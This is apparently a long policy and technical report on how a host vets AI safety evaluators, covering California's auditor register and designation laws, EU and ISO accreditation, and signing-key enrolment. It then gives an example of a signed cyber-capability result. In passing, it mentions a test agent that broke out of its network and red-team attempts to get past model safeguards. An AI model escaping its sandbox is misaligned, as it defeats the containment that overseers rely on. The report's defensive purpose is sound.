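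The rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they have audited is weak. An earlier draft barred auditors from accepting employment with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and start job talks with the developer as soon as the audit ends. A gate operator whose own criteria include questions about job offers and recent employers will learn more than the register requires.

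Licensed accountants also have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's own standards and their report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This arrangement is reasonable because accountancy has had a long time to develop rules on independence, but a large accounting firm's registration is no evidence that it can elicit a dangerous capability from a model.

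Every covered audit must end with a report to the audited company. The report gives the audit's scope and objectives, the results with supporting documentation, and, where appropriate, suggested remedies for any deficiency. It also covers whether the company followed its internal safety standards and what the auditor could not assess because of gaps in evidence or access. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit complied with the law.

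A gate operator should read the description of limitations first. It may be hard to get, because the law obliges the auditor to give the report to the audited company, not to publish it, so host H would have to ask D for a copy. The law does not specify a cryptographic signature or require a digest of the model, so a report could comply fully and still leave H unsure which version of M it concerned.

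Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and a violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. The auditor first receives written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 also forbids auditors from retaliating against employees who report them, and requires auditors to keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. These rules help a gate operator, which has no power of its own to protect a whistleblower or demand old files.

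### When the rules take effect

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward some of their deadlines in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The register opens on 1 December 2027. The Mondaq summary gives that date in one place but 1 May 2027 in another, which is the date for the criteria for independent verification organisations.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
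|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes criteria for independent verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered covered audits begins | 1 January 2029 | No change |

For about 13 months, the register may be open without auditors having to join it. Registering early shows some willingness to accept the duties, but an auditor that waits has done nothing wrong. The order sets no date by which the agency must designate its first independent verification organisation.

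### Independent verification organisations

Designation involves more scrutiny than registration. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an independent verification organisation as an auditor that the agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims.

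The agency will write the detailed criteria, but the law sets a minimum. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and identify suitable measures, employs people with enough technical skill, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An organisation may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the findings. The organisation must not rely on the companies for its operations or management. The agency's interpretation of that last rule will matter a great deal to evaluators who work in a developer's offices and on its computers.

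The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider grounds including false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records, and lapses in cybersecurity. Each designated organisation will report every year on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding that are relevant to its independence. The first report comes at least 12 months after designation, so a gate operator that wants to know who funds a newly designated organisation will have to ask.

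Mondaq describes designation as a tier built on registration. This is the law firm's reading, as SB 813 does not make registration a condition of designation. However, a designated organisation that wants to conduct covered audits after 2028 will still have to register, because AB 1405 does not exempt designated organisations.

The bill expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A host or buyer could itself require designation, but it would be wise to wait until the agency has designated enough organisations to give developers a choice.

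### The legal weight of an audit

If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI model, SB 813 makes the existence of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, provided the audit followed a standard identified under the law. The claimant may therefore win even if such an audit exists.

An earlier draft offered developers much more. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified at the time of the injury, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, probably rightly, since it would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

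Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear. The provision could also work against a developer. It concerns the fact that an audit took place, whatever the outcome, and an audit that found a fault the developer then ignored would be awkward evidence for the defence. A gate operator should not approve a model because it expects an audit to protect it in court.

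### The proposals of November 2026

Newsom's order also asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, and published its report on 18 November. None of its recommendations is law. The legislature can take up new bills from 7 December.

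According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that these companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would replace a voluntary system with a compulsory one.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a proposal under which California would license independent verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose who examines them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good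 terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them.

Assignment would deal with that pressure more directly than any disclosure rule, and a later section considers the evidence for assigning evaluators at random. But evaluators specialise, so an official who assigned a biology test to a cybersecurity firm would get an independent but worthless report. Licensing could make the shortage of evaluators worse if the requirements suit large firms better than small nonprofits. The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. That seems a poor choice of tax because it makes outside scrutiny more expensive.

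### Europe, other states and Washington

The European Union's AI Act has an official list of assessors, called notified bodies, but their work is different from the evaluations this report covers. A member state approves each body to check whether certain products comply with EU law, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw that approval. Under the Act, a notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses and of that company's competitors, and it must have suitable staff and liability insurance.

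Notified bodies assess some high-risk AI systems, including certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. They do not approve general-purpose models like the ones behind chatbots. A host that found an evaluator on the EU's list would know that a government had examined it, but perhaps only for its ability to assess software in medical scanners.

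For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's code of practice sets criteria for outside evaluators but doesn't list approved ones. An evaluator qualifies if it has significant expertise in the risk area and experience in testing models, appropriate information security, and an agreement to protect confidential business information. The developer applies these criteria when it chooses its evaluators. A gate operator can use the same criteria, but it has to ask the developer how the chosen evaluator met them. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and their appointment would be better evidence of official trust than a developer's choice.

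California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026). A gate operator that works under the Illinois law, SB 315, should check that law's provisions on auditors before relying on a Californian designation.

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A promise to hire an auditor is welcome, but it doesn't establish which auditors are competent. Congress had passed no law on the subject by mid-November, so a gate operator cannot yet rely on the proposed FRONTIER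 Act.

Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that Executive Order 14409, a federal order of June 2026, has federal agencies build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models cross the threshold. Companies take part voluntarily. Hickok objects that outsiders cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether the agency applies it consistently. Publishing the test could show attackers which weaknesses the government can't detect, but a private host can hardly base its own decision on a result if it isn't allowed to know what the result means.

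### Accreditation under international standards

Accreditation is the only approval discussed here that routinely involves watching an organisation do its job. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, sends assessors to interview the applicant's staff, watch them carry out tests and trace reported results back to the original records. If satisfied, the body issues a certificate whose scope lists the kinds of work it covers, and returns periodically to check that the organisation still meets the required standards.

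The assessors work from international standards, and four of these are relevant to AI evaluators.

| Standard | Who it covers | Fit with tests of model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Good for fixed, repeatable tests |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Good for expert examination that needs judgement |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Poor until there are agreed requirements for a safe model |
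| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | None, because it covers how a company manages AI |

ISO/IEC 17025 is the closest match for AI evaluation. A laboratory has to show that its method measures what it is supposed to measure, state how uncertain its results are where this matters, and compare its performance with that of other laboratories. If an evaluator sends model M 500 fixed requests for attack code and M complies with 20, the compliance rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 6.1%. An accredited laboratory would be expected to know this interval and to have checked that its scoring program can tell working code from broken code.

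However, the most important safety tests are often not fixed. A skilled team may spend two weeks trying to get past a model's safeguards, changing its approach every day based on what it finds. The interval above covers only requests like the 500 in the test, so it doesn't show what a more inventive attacker could achieve. Accreditation for the fixed test would be good evidence that the evaluator works carefully, but weak evidence that it can devise new attacks.

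ISO/IEC 17020 is better suited to this open-ended work. It covers bodies that inspect things such as lifts, pressure vessels and industrial plants, and it allows them to rely on professional judgement where the requirements are general. Its 2012 edition also distinguishes fully independent inspectors from those who belong to the organisation that makes or uses what they inspect. That distinction would be useful for AI, because a developer's own testing team and an outside nonprofit may publish reports that look much the same.

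ISO/IEC 17065 would apply to an organisation that certified models as safe. The organisation would need requirements to certify against, and no widely accepted set exists for the safety of frontier models. Developers also update models often, so the certifier would have to decide which changes invalidate a certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the easiest to misread because it is specifically about AI. It sets requirements for bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. The auditors check policies, responsibilities and records. An evaluator accredited on this basis might be very good at checking whether D reviews its risks every quarter but not know how to test model M.

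Accreditation bodies also examine one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's certificates as equivalent, which is called mutual recognition. The arrangement for laboratories developed under the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. It usually lets an importer in Germany accept a test report from an accredited laboratory in Japan without inspecting the laboratory. A cloud host with customers in many countries would benefit from the same kind of arrangement. But mutual recognition only establishes that two bodies accredit to the same standard. It can't make up for the lack of an agreed test, and it doesn't cover state approvals such as California's designations.

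### Is registration premature?

Some critics think California is regulating auditors before anyone has settled what a good audit is. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where appropriate ones are available. Where there are none, even a careless auditor can comply. Auditors must also display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, but the notice that registration is not an endorsement has to appear only on the agency's website. A buyer who sees the number in a brochure could easily take it for a mark of quality.

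The history of SB 813 gives this criticism some weight. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have had a state commission write minimum standards based on legal compliance, and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. Legislators removed the commission. The agency must now identify and consider standards that others have developed, and convene working groups of engineers and safety experts to advise on them.

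The objection is weaker against registration, because keeping records, protecting whistleblowers, disclosing methods and refusing to audit one's own work are sensible duties whichever test turns out to be best. *Trust but Verify* describes an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A register avoids that dilemma because it commits the state to very little. The objection is stronger against designation, because the agency vouches for an organisation's expertise when it designates it, and needs some standard for judging that expertise.

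Registration may be expensive for the auditors. The agency estimated that the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That figure is for a 2025 draft, and the final version's cost may differ. The law allows the agency to charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the register. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole estimate, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year on average. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a nonprofit with a dozen staff might stop doing covered audits.

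### Will different rules fragment the field?

BSA, the software industry's trade association, argues that SB 813 could lead California away from international standards. It says an audit should count in more than one place because companies build and sell AI across borders. Otherwise, an evaluator could end up preparing separate reports on the same test for California, Illinois and Brussels, which would leave less time for testing.

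BSA acknowledges that the bill tries to prevent this duplication. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and let organisations reuse reports prepared for substantially similar rules. The words "where practicable" leave the agency a lot of discretion, so the outcome depends on the criteria due in May 2027. BSA has an interest because its members would be among the companies audited, and BSA (2025) opposed AB 1405 as well. Its point about duplication is still sound.

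Gate operators can reduce the problem themselves. If a host accepts either a Californian designation or an equivalent accreditation from elsewhere, evaluators have no reason to collect both. Hosts should not require every available credential, because that would favour evaluators with large legal departments over those with good researchers.

### An inspector of auditors

Lists and standards mostly concern what an evaluator is able to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that would check whether evaluators had done their work properly. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Every year the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read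 the working papers and question the staff. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

An inspector of AI evaluators could work in much the same way. It would choose a finished evaluation, read the logs and the contract, and compare them with the published report. For a sample of cases, it could rerun the test on the same version of the model. These checks could expose an evaluator that stopped early, left out an unwelcome result or let the developer rewrite its conclusions, none of which registration paperwork would reveal.

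The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a related body that would both fund and accredit evaluators. It argues that safety claims rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they have chosen. This is overstated, since government institutes also test models, though they still largely depend on developers for access. The clearinghouse would free evaluators from their dependence on developers, but they would then depend on it for both their income and their right to work, so it would need careful oversight.

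Financial inspectors can still read last year's accounts, but either body might find that a developer had withdrawn or altered the model an evaluator tested. Developers would therefore have to preserve the tested versions and give inspectors access to them. The inspectors would also come from the same small field as the evaluators, so early inspections might be lenient.

### What the gate operator must still check

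| List or approval | What it verifies | What the gate operator must still check |
|---|---|---|
| California's register | The auditor has filed information and accepted legal duties | Competence, and ties to the developer |
| California's designation under SB 813 | The agency has judged expertise and independence | Skill in the risk area, and current funding |
| Californian licence (proposed) | Nothing yet | Whether it becomes law, and on what terms |
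| EU notified body | A state has approved it for certain regulated products | Any ability to test general-purpose models |
| EU code of practice | The developer considers the evaluator qualified | The developer's reasons, and all the evidence |
| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | Competence in the tests listed in the scope | Whether those tests answer the gate's question |
| ISO/IEC 42006 accreditation | Competence to audit how companies manage AI | All testing of the model |

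Suppose host H renews its recognition of the three evaluators in early 2028, when California's register is open. B has registered because it also audits developers' compliance with SB 53. H copies B's legal name, accreditations and operating procedure from the register into its admission file, which saves a few hours of correspondence, but still asks for B's latest income from D. A has not registered, which H disregards because A only tests what models can do.

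C has ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for a fixed test of whether models refuse requests for attack code. H reads the accreditation's scope and decides that C need not repeat the refusals part of the cyber proficiency test. C must still show that it can find hidden flaws through open-ended work. The accreditation does not cover C's biology tests, so H examines them as before.

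## Tying an evaluator organisation to a signing key

Host H has recognised evaluator B and now needs to add B's public key to its list. If it adds the wrong key, its software will accept forged results and reject genuine ones.

Suppose an impostor wants H to believe that model M has passed B's tests. The impostor registers B's domain name with .org in place of .com, copies B's logo from a published report, and generates a pair of keys in under a second. It writes a favourable report, signs it and sends it to H with the public key attached. H's software checks the signature against the attached key and returns "valid". This is correct, because whoever holds the matching private key did sign the file and nobody has changed it since. But the impostor supplied the key, so the check doesn't show whether B signed the report.

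*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of AI decisions. Each record contains a public key, but the recipient must already have the signer's key from another source and must reject the record if the two differ. This prevents an impostor from signing a record with their own key and passing it off as someone else's. A gate should check signed safety results in the same way.

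The Coalition for Secure AI includes the signer's identity in its model of a claim, which ends with the words "as attested by identity A". H has chosen which identities to trust by making its list of recognised evaluators, but it can use the list only if it knows which key belongs to which evaluator.

### Enrolling an evaluator

Enrolment is the procedure by which a gate operator links a key to an organisation. It has five steps:

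1. Confirm the legal entity.
2. Confirm that the person enrolling may act for it.
3. Have the evaluator prove that it holds the private key.
4. Confirm the key's fingerprint through a second channel.
5. Record the key's scope and expiry date.

First, the operator looks the evaluator up in the official company or charity register and records its registered name and number. A trading name is not enough, since two companies in different countries can share one. The operator should also get the evaluator's phone number from a source older than the enrolment request, such as a past contract, because the number in the request may belong to an impostor.

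A genuine employee may not have the authority to act for the evaluator, so the operator asks for a letter from a registered director naming the people who may enrol and replace keys. The letter should name at least two people so that the operator still has someone to contact when one leaves.

The evaluator proves that it holds the private key by signing a challenge, which contains a random number the operator has just generated, the operator's name and the date. Without this proof, a dishonest applicant could submit evaluator A's public key as its own and claim credit for A's signed results. Sigstore, the public signing service, also requires proof of possession before it issues a certificate.

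A fingerprint is a digest of the public key, usually written as 64 characters. The operator phones the number it found earlier and asks a person named in the director's letter to read the fingerprint aloud. Both sides should compare all 64 characters, because generating another key that matches all of them is far beyond any computer. If they compare only the first four and last four, an impostor can keep generating keys until one matches. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, or around 12 hours on a computer that makes 100,000 keys a second.

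Finally, the operator records which statements the key may sign, who enrolled it and when it expires. The key should expire no later than the evaluator's recognition does.

### What the standards cover

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted in June 2026, covers signed statements about products, including audit reports. It requires signers to protect their private keys, avoid using a key for more than one purpose, and replace keys at suitable intervals. An evaluator that followed it would not sign safety results with the key it uses for its software. The standard does not specify how recipients find a signer's key or which signers they should trust, so a gate operator still has to design its own enrolment.

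Chueayen's proposal also leaves out how to distribute and replace keys, and it has a much lower status. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anybody may submit and which expires within six months. The IETF's standard notice says that it is inappropriate to cite such drafts except as "work in progress". A supplier that advertises compliance with an individual draft has not met an adopted standard. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper is not a formal standard either, though the coalition's governing board approved it.

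### Four ways to publish the link

A gate operator can keep evaluators' keys itself or rely on somebody else to vouch for them.

| Method | Whom the operator must trust | When a signer leaves | How the evaluator replaces a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key on the gate's own list | Its own staff | Evaluator removes the person's access, and replaces the key if they could have copied it | Signs the new key with the old one, and every operator updates its list |
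| Certificate or EU seal | The certificate authority | As above, and the authority revokes the certificate if the key changes | Gets a new certificate from the authority |
| Sigstore | Sigstore, the login provider and the evaluator's account administrators | Evaluator closes the account | Has no need to, because each signature uses a new key |
| Verifiable credential | The accreditor or other issuer | As for a key on the gate's list | Gets a new credential from the issuer |

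#### Keys on the gate's own list

The simplest method is for each gate operator to keep the evaluators' keys itself. This requires no trust in outsiders, but it repeats work. If 10 operators each recognise the same 20 evaluators, they need 200 enrolments between them. With a shared certifier, each evaluator would enrol once, and each operator would only have to decide whether to trust the certifier.

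Evaluators can make updates easier by publishing their current keys at a fixed address on their own website. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), another individual draft, which expired on 2 October 2026, proposes this for AI developers. The developer publishes a new key before using it and leaves the old one up for a recommended 30 days so that recipients can still check recent output. Thirty days would be too short for H, which accepts results up to 90 days old. An intruder who takes over the evaluator's website could also replace the published key, so H should call the evaluator to confirm any new key before updating its list.

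#### Certificate authorities and EU seals

A certificate is only as reliable as the authority's check on the applicant. Many website certificates show only that the applicant controls a domain, so the impostor can get one for its lookalike domain. H should accept only certificates whose issuer has verified the organisation, and compare the registration number as well as the name. It should also limit which authorities it accepts, since any of them could mistakenly issue a certificate in B's name.

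The EU has a strict version of this arrangement, called a qualified electronic seal. An electronic seal is the equivalent of an electronic signature for a legal person, such as a company. A qualified seal needs a certificate from a provider that a member state supervises, and a device that meets legal requirements for protecting the key. The certificate gives the organisation's name and any registration number. EU courts presume that the sealed data is intact and that its stated origin is correct, but not that its contents are true.

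*Article 24 Requirements for qualified trust service providers*, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires the provider to verify the organisation's identity before issuing the certificate. The provider may meet an authorised representative in person or use certain remote methods. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) sets common reference standards for these identity checks, but applies only from 19 August 2027.

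A qualified seal is probably the best evidence of legal identity that an evaluator in the EU can offer. It does not identify the member of staff who applied it, so the evaluator has to keep its own record of who did. A host that keeps its own list of keys can still use a seal by asking the evaluator to seal the enrolment form, which would confirm the legal entity with little extra work.

#### Sigstore's login identities

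To sign a file with Sigstore, a staff member logs in with a Microsoft, Google or GitHub account, and the software creates a pair of keys in the computer's memory. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate linking the public key to the account's email address, which lasts only 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. The software signs the file with the private key and then destroys that key. A public log records the time of signing, so a recipient can confirm months later that the certificate was valid when the file was signed.

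This makes the login account as powerful as a key. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the service accepts a valid login from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity. Anyone who takes over the account can sign as the evaluator, and so can an administrator who resets its password. Before admitting B, H found that two former employees could still log in to B's test systems. A similar lapse with B's email accounts would have let them sign results in B's name. Sigstore does not watch for improperly obtained certificates, so B would have to monitor the log itself.

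H's list would need to name the exact email address and login provider, because if H accepted any valid Sigstore certificate, an impostor with a free Google account would pass. The evaluator also has to choose between personal and shared accounts. If signers use personal accounts, H must update its list whenever one of them leaves. A shared account avoids this but makes it harder to tell who signed.

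Public logging can be awkward for confidential work, because an entry might reveal that B signed something shortly before a developer released a new model. B could run its own copy of Sigstore to avoid this, but would lose much of the convenience.

#### Verifiable credentials

A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement about a person or organisation in a format published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. An accreditation body could issue B a credential stating that a certain public key belongs to B and that B is accredited for certain cyber tests until the end of the year. H would check three links:

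- the accreditor's key, which H has enrolled itself;
- the accreditor's signature on the credential, which covers B's name, key and scope;
- B's signature on the safety result.

Every link has to hold when B signs the result. If the credential expired the day before, or covers only cyber tests when the result concerns biology, the chain fails even though both signatures are valid.

Credentials improve on ordinary certificates because they can record B's competence as well as its identity. But the W3C format doesn't restrict who may issue one. An impostor could invent an "International AI Accreditation Council" and issue itself an excellent credential in that name, so H must enrol accreditors as carefully as evaluators. EU law has a similar document, the qualified electronic attestation of attributes, whose issuer must verify the attributes as well as the holder's identity. The issuer could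 confirm that B is accredited, but it would not repeat the accreditor's assessment.

For a host with three evaluators, the best choice is to keep their keys on its own list. It has to maintain the list anyway, and three phone calls a year take less work than assessing a certificate authority. A buyer that recognises dozens of evaluators would do better with certificates, or with credentials once accreditors issue them. The buyer doesn't have to commit to either Sigstore or conventional certificates, because the signature format that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends can carry both.

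### Protecting the key inside the evaluator

Enrolment shows that a key belongs to the evaluator, but the evaluator has to make sure that nobody misuses it. It can store the private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files on request without releasing the key, so somebody who copies every file on the evaluator's computers still won't have it. But an intruder who controls a computer connected to the device may be able to request signatures, so the evaluator should disconnect the device when it isn't in use. Evaluators that test models' hacking skills should also keep it off the test network, in case an agent breaks out as OpenAI's did.

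Sharif recommends three levels of key. A root key that lasts for years stays in certified hardware and signs keys that last for months. Those keys authorise others that last for days or weeks and sign the everyday output. This makes sense for a developer that signs millions of answers, but an evaluator that issues a few reports a month needs only two levels. It could keep a root key in a safe and use it once or twice a year to sign a new working key. H would enrol the root key and accept any working key signed with it, so B could replace a working key without H having to enrol the new one.

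An evaluator that keeps its key secret could still sign a report that someone had changed after the tests, if the signer doesn't check it. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the attackers altered the company's software before SolarWinds signed it, so the company put a genuine signature on malicious code. (The Coalition for Secure AI mistakenly cites this attack as an example of the danger of leaked keys.) To reduce this risk, the signer should be someone who did not run the tests. Before signing, they should compare the findings with the test records and check that the model's digest matches the one the testers recorded.

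The evaluator can also require two people to approve each signature. Suppose it has three authorised signers, and each has a 5% chance of falling for a particular trick, independently of the others. If one signer can act alone, an attacker who approaches one of them succeeds 5% of the time. If any two of the three must approve, an attacker who approaches all three succeeds about 0.7% of the time. The real benefit is smaller, because an email that fools one signer is more likely to fool colleagues in the same office.

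Requiring two out of three signers is also more practical than requiring two out of two. If each signer is away on 10% of days, both signers in a pair are available only 81% of the time, while at least two of three are available 97% of the time. A very small evaluator may have to ask a board member to be the third signer.

Some hardware modules can enforce this rule, but the gate operator sees only one signature and must trust the evaluator that the rule was followed. If each signer has a separate key and the gate requires two signatures, the operator can check this directly. The extra work is worthwhile for results that could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

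### Subcontractors and larger firms

An evaluator, B, may need to hire an outside laboratory, L, to judge whether model M's instructions for growing a virus would work. B should never lend L its signing key, because nobody could then tell which of them had approved a result. L should sign its findings with its own key, and B should sign the complete result, which names L and describes L's part.

L also needs B's signed confirmation of the assignment. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, examined a similar problem among companies whose AI agents pass work to one another. If only the company receiving the work signs the record of who assigned it, a thief with that company's key can claim to be working for anyone. Requiring the assigning company to sign as well prevents this, unless the thief has both keys.

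Liu and Yu tried this with a local AI model and services that ran on one machine. All 30 genuine tasks passed the check, and a claim made with only the stolen key failed. Tasks took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without signed records. The trial was small and was not run between real organisations, but an extra 42 milliseconds would not matter in an evaluation that takes weeks. The design also relies on a vetted list of companies, and the second signature gives no protection if a thief can join that list.

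For H, competence is a bigger problem than forgery. B's own staff took the proficiency test in biology, so if L now does most of the biology work, B's score is weak evidence that the result is reliable. H should require B to name any subcontractor that contributed substantially, and should assess L separately if B relies on it regularly.

Large firms create the opposite problem, because one name can cover thousands of people who have never tested a model. For example, a key certified only as Accenture's would not show that the team at Faculty, its AI business, had approved a report. The enrolment should name both the legal entity and the unit, and the unit should control its own key. Many international accounting firms are networks of legally separate national companies, so H should not assume that recognising a network's British firm also covers its American one.

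Evaluators who work in a developer's offices need a way to sign results that the developer does not control. If members of METR's team at Anthropic signed through accounts that Anthropic administers, Anthropic would be technically able to sign in their names. They should sign on METR's own equipment, after checking that the text is the version they approved.

### B's enrolment and a failed impersonation

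Once B has closed the two former employees' accounts, H enrols its key.

| Step | What H does |
|---|---|
| Legal entity | Finds B in the company register and records its name and number |
| Authority | Gets a letter from a registered director naming B's head of operations and its lawyer |
| Possession | Sends a random challenge, which B signs correctly |
| Fingerprint | Phones B on the number in last year's contract and compares all 64 characters with the head of operations |
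| Scope and expiry | Allows the key to sign cyber and biology results for 12 months |

B keeps the key in a hardware module that requires two of B's three signers to approve each signature. H and B also agree on how B will replace the key. B must sign the new key with the old one and confirm the change by phone. If B can no longer use the old key, it must repeat the whole enrolment.

Five weeks later, H receives an email that appears to come from B's head of operations. It says that B replaced its signing key after an employee left, and it includes the new public key and a favourable cyber result for M. The result's signature is valid under the new key, but H's software rejects the result because that key is not on the list.

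An employee at H, under pressure to approve M before the weekend, asks the sender to sign the new key with the old one. The sender replies that the old hardware module has broken and offers to confirm everything on a video call. The explanation is plausible, but H's rule now requires a full enrolment, so the employee declines the call and phones the number already on file.

B's head of operations has not sent any email, and the old module works. They compare the sender's address with B's and find that it ends in .org instead of .com. H keeps the message as evidence, B warns the other hosts that recognise it, and M has to wait for a genuine result.

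## Writing the signed safety result

Host H can now confirm which statements come from evaluator A's key, but whether it can act on one depends on what A wrote. If the statement contained only "Model M is safe", H could verify the signature but still wouldn't know which version A had tested, by what standard, or whether the result was out of date. A has to include this information where H's software can find it.

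### The statement and its envelope

The in-toto framework provides a ready-made outer structure. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has four parts:

- the type, which identifies the version of the in-toto format;
- the subject, which lists the files that the statement concerns, each with its digest;
- the predicate type, a web-style address that identifies the kind of claim;
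- the predicate, which contains the claim itself.

Software matches the subject by its digest alone, and the name is optional. If A labels the subject "Model M" but enters the digest of an older model, the statement applies to the older model. A may give several digests of one file, each made with a different method, and a match on any of them counts. H should accept only SHA-256 digests, because researchers have created different files that share a digest under the older SHA-1 method.

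A must also decide what to list as the subject. It tested M's weights together with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and safeguards. If A lists all three as subjects, software that looks up any one will find the result, even if the other two have changed since. It is safer to list only the weights as the subject and put the digests of the system prompt and safeguards in the predicate, where H's software must check them as well.

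The specification allows an empty predicate, so a statement can follow the format and make no claim about safety. The framework's maintainers publish some ready-made predicates. One of these, in-toto's TestResult, has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a web address, and the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. It works for ordinary software but has no dedicated field for a margin of error, a threshold or the evaluator's income, so A needs a different predicate type. Ideally, A, B and C would share one so that H doesn't have to write software for three formats. They could borrow the fields for test settings from *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a common format for evaluation results.

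Once the statement is ready, A's software places it in an envelope, a small file that also contains a label for the statement's format and one or more signatures. The *DSSE Protocol* (2024) defines the signing method, Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). The signature covers both the label and the statement, so nobody can pass the signed text off as another kind of document. According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, the software signs a string that contains the label's length, the label, the statement's length and the statement. The lengths fix where the label ends and the statement begins.

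The envelope can also carry a key ID that suggests which key to try. The signature doesn't cover this ID, so anyone who handles the envelope can change it. H's software may use the ID to save time, but must identify the signer by the enrolled key that verifies the signature. If H requires signatures from two of an evaluator's staff, the software must also count them, because an envelope with two signatures remains valid if somebody removes one.

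### A's cyber result on model M

In the example, developer D supplies M's files to H under contract but does not publish them. Evaluator A never receives the files, so it sends requests to M over the internet and reads the replies. H still wants to know whether M, with its safeguards on, gives a moderately skilled user real help with a break-in.

A's test consists of 120 tasks, each a step in an attack, such as getting from a receptionist's laptop to the payroll server. A chose tasks that moderately skilled people had failed to complete in a day without AI, so every task that M completes counts as real help. The predicate contains these fields:

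| Field | A's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Root digest of M's files, as supplied by D |
| System prompt | Digest of D's standard prompt |
| Tools | Command line inside a closed test network, no internet |
| Safeguards | On, with a digest of their configuration; second run with them off |
| Test suite | A's intrusion tasks, version 2.1 |
| Attempts | 10 per task, up to 10 million tokens each |
| Score | 4 of 120 tasks completed at least once, or 3.3% (95% interval 0.9% to 8.3%) |
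| Conclusion | Pass, because the top of the interval is below H's threshold of 10% |
| Access | Queries and reasoning traces, for 20 business days |
| Dates | Tested 5 to 30 April 2027, signed 7 May 2027 |
| Expiry | 29 July 2027, or on any change to the model, prompt, tools or safeguards |
| Limitations | Single steps only, no complete attacks; a larger token budget might raise the score |
| Payment and conflicts | No payment from D; a donor of 15% of A's budget owns shares in D |
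| Developer's rights | D could redact security details but not change conclusions; it removed two passages |

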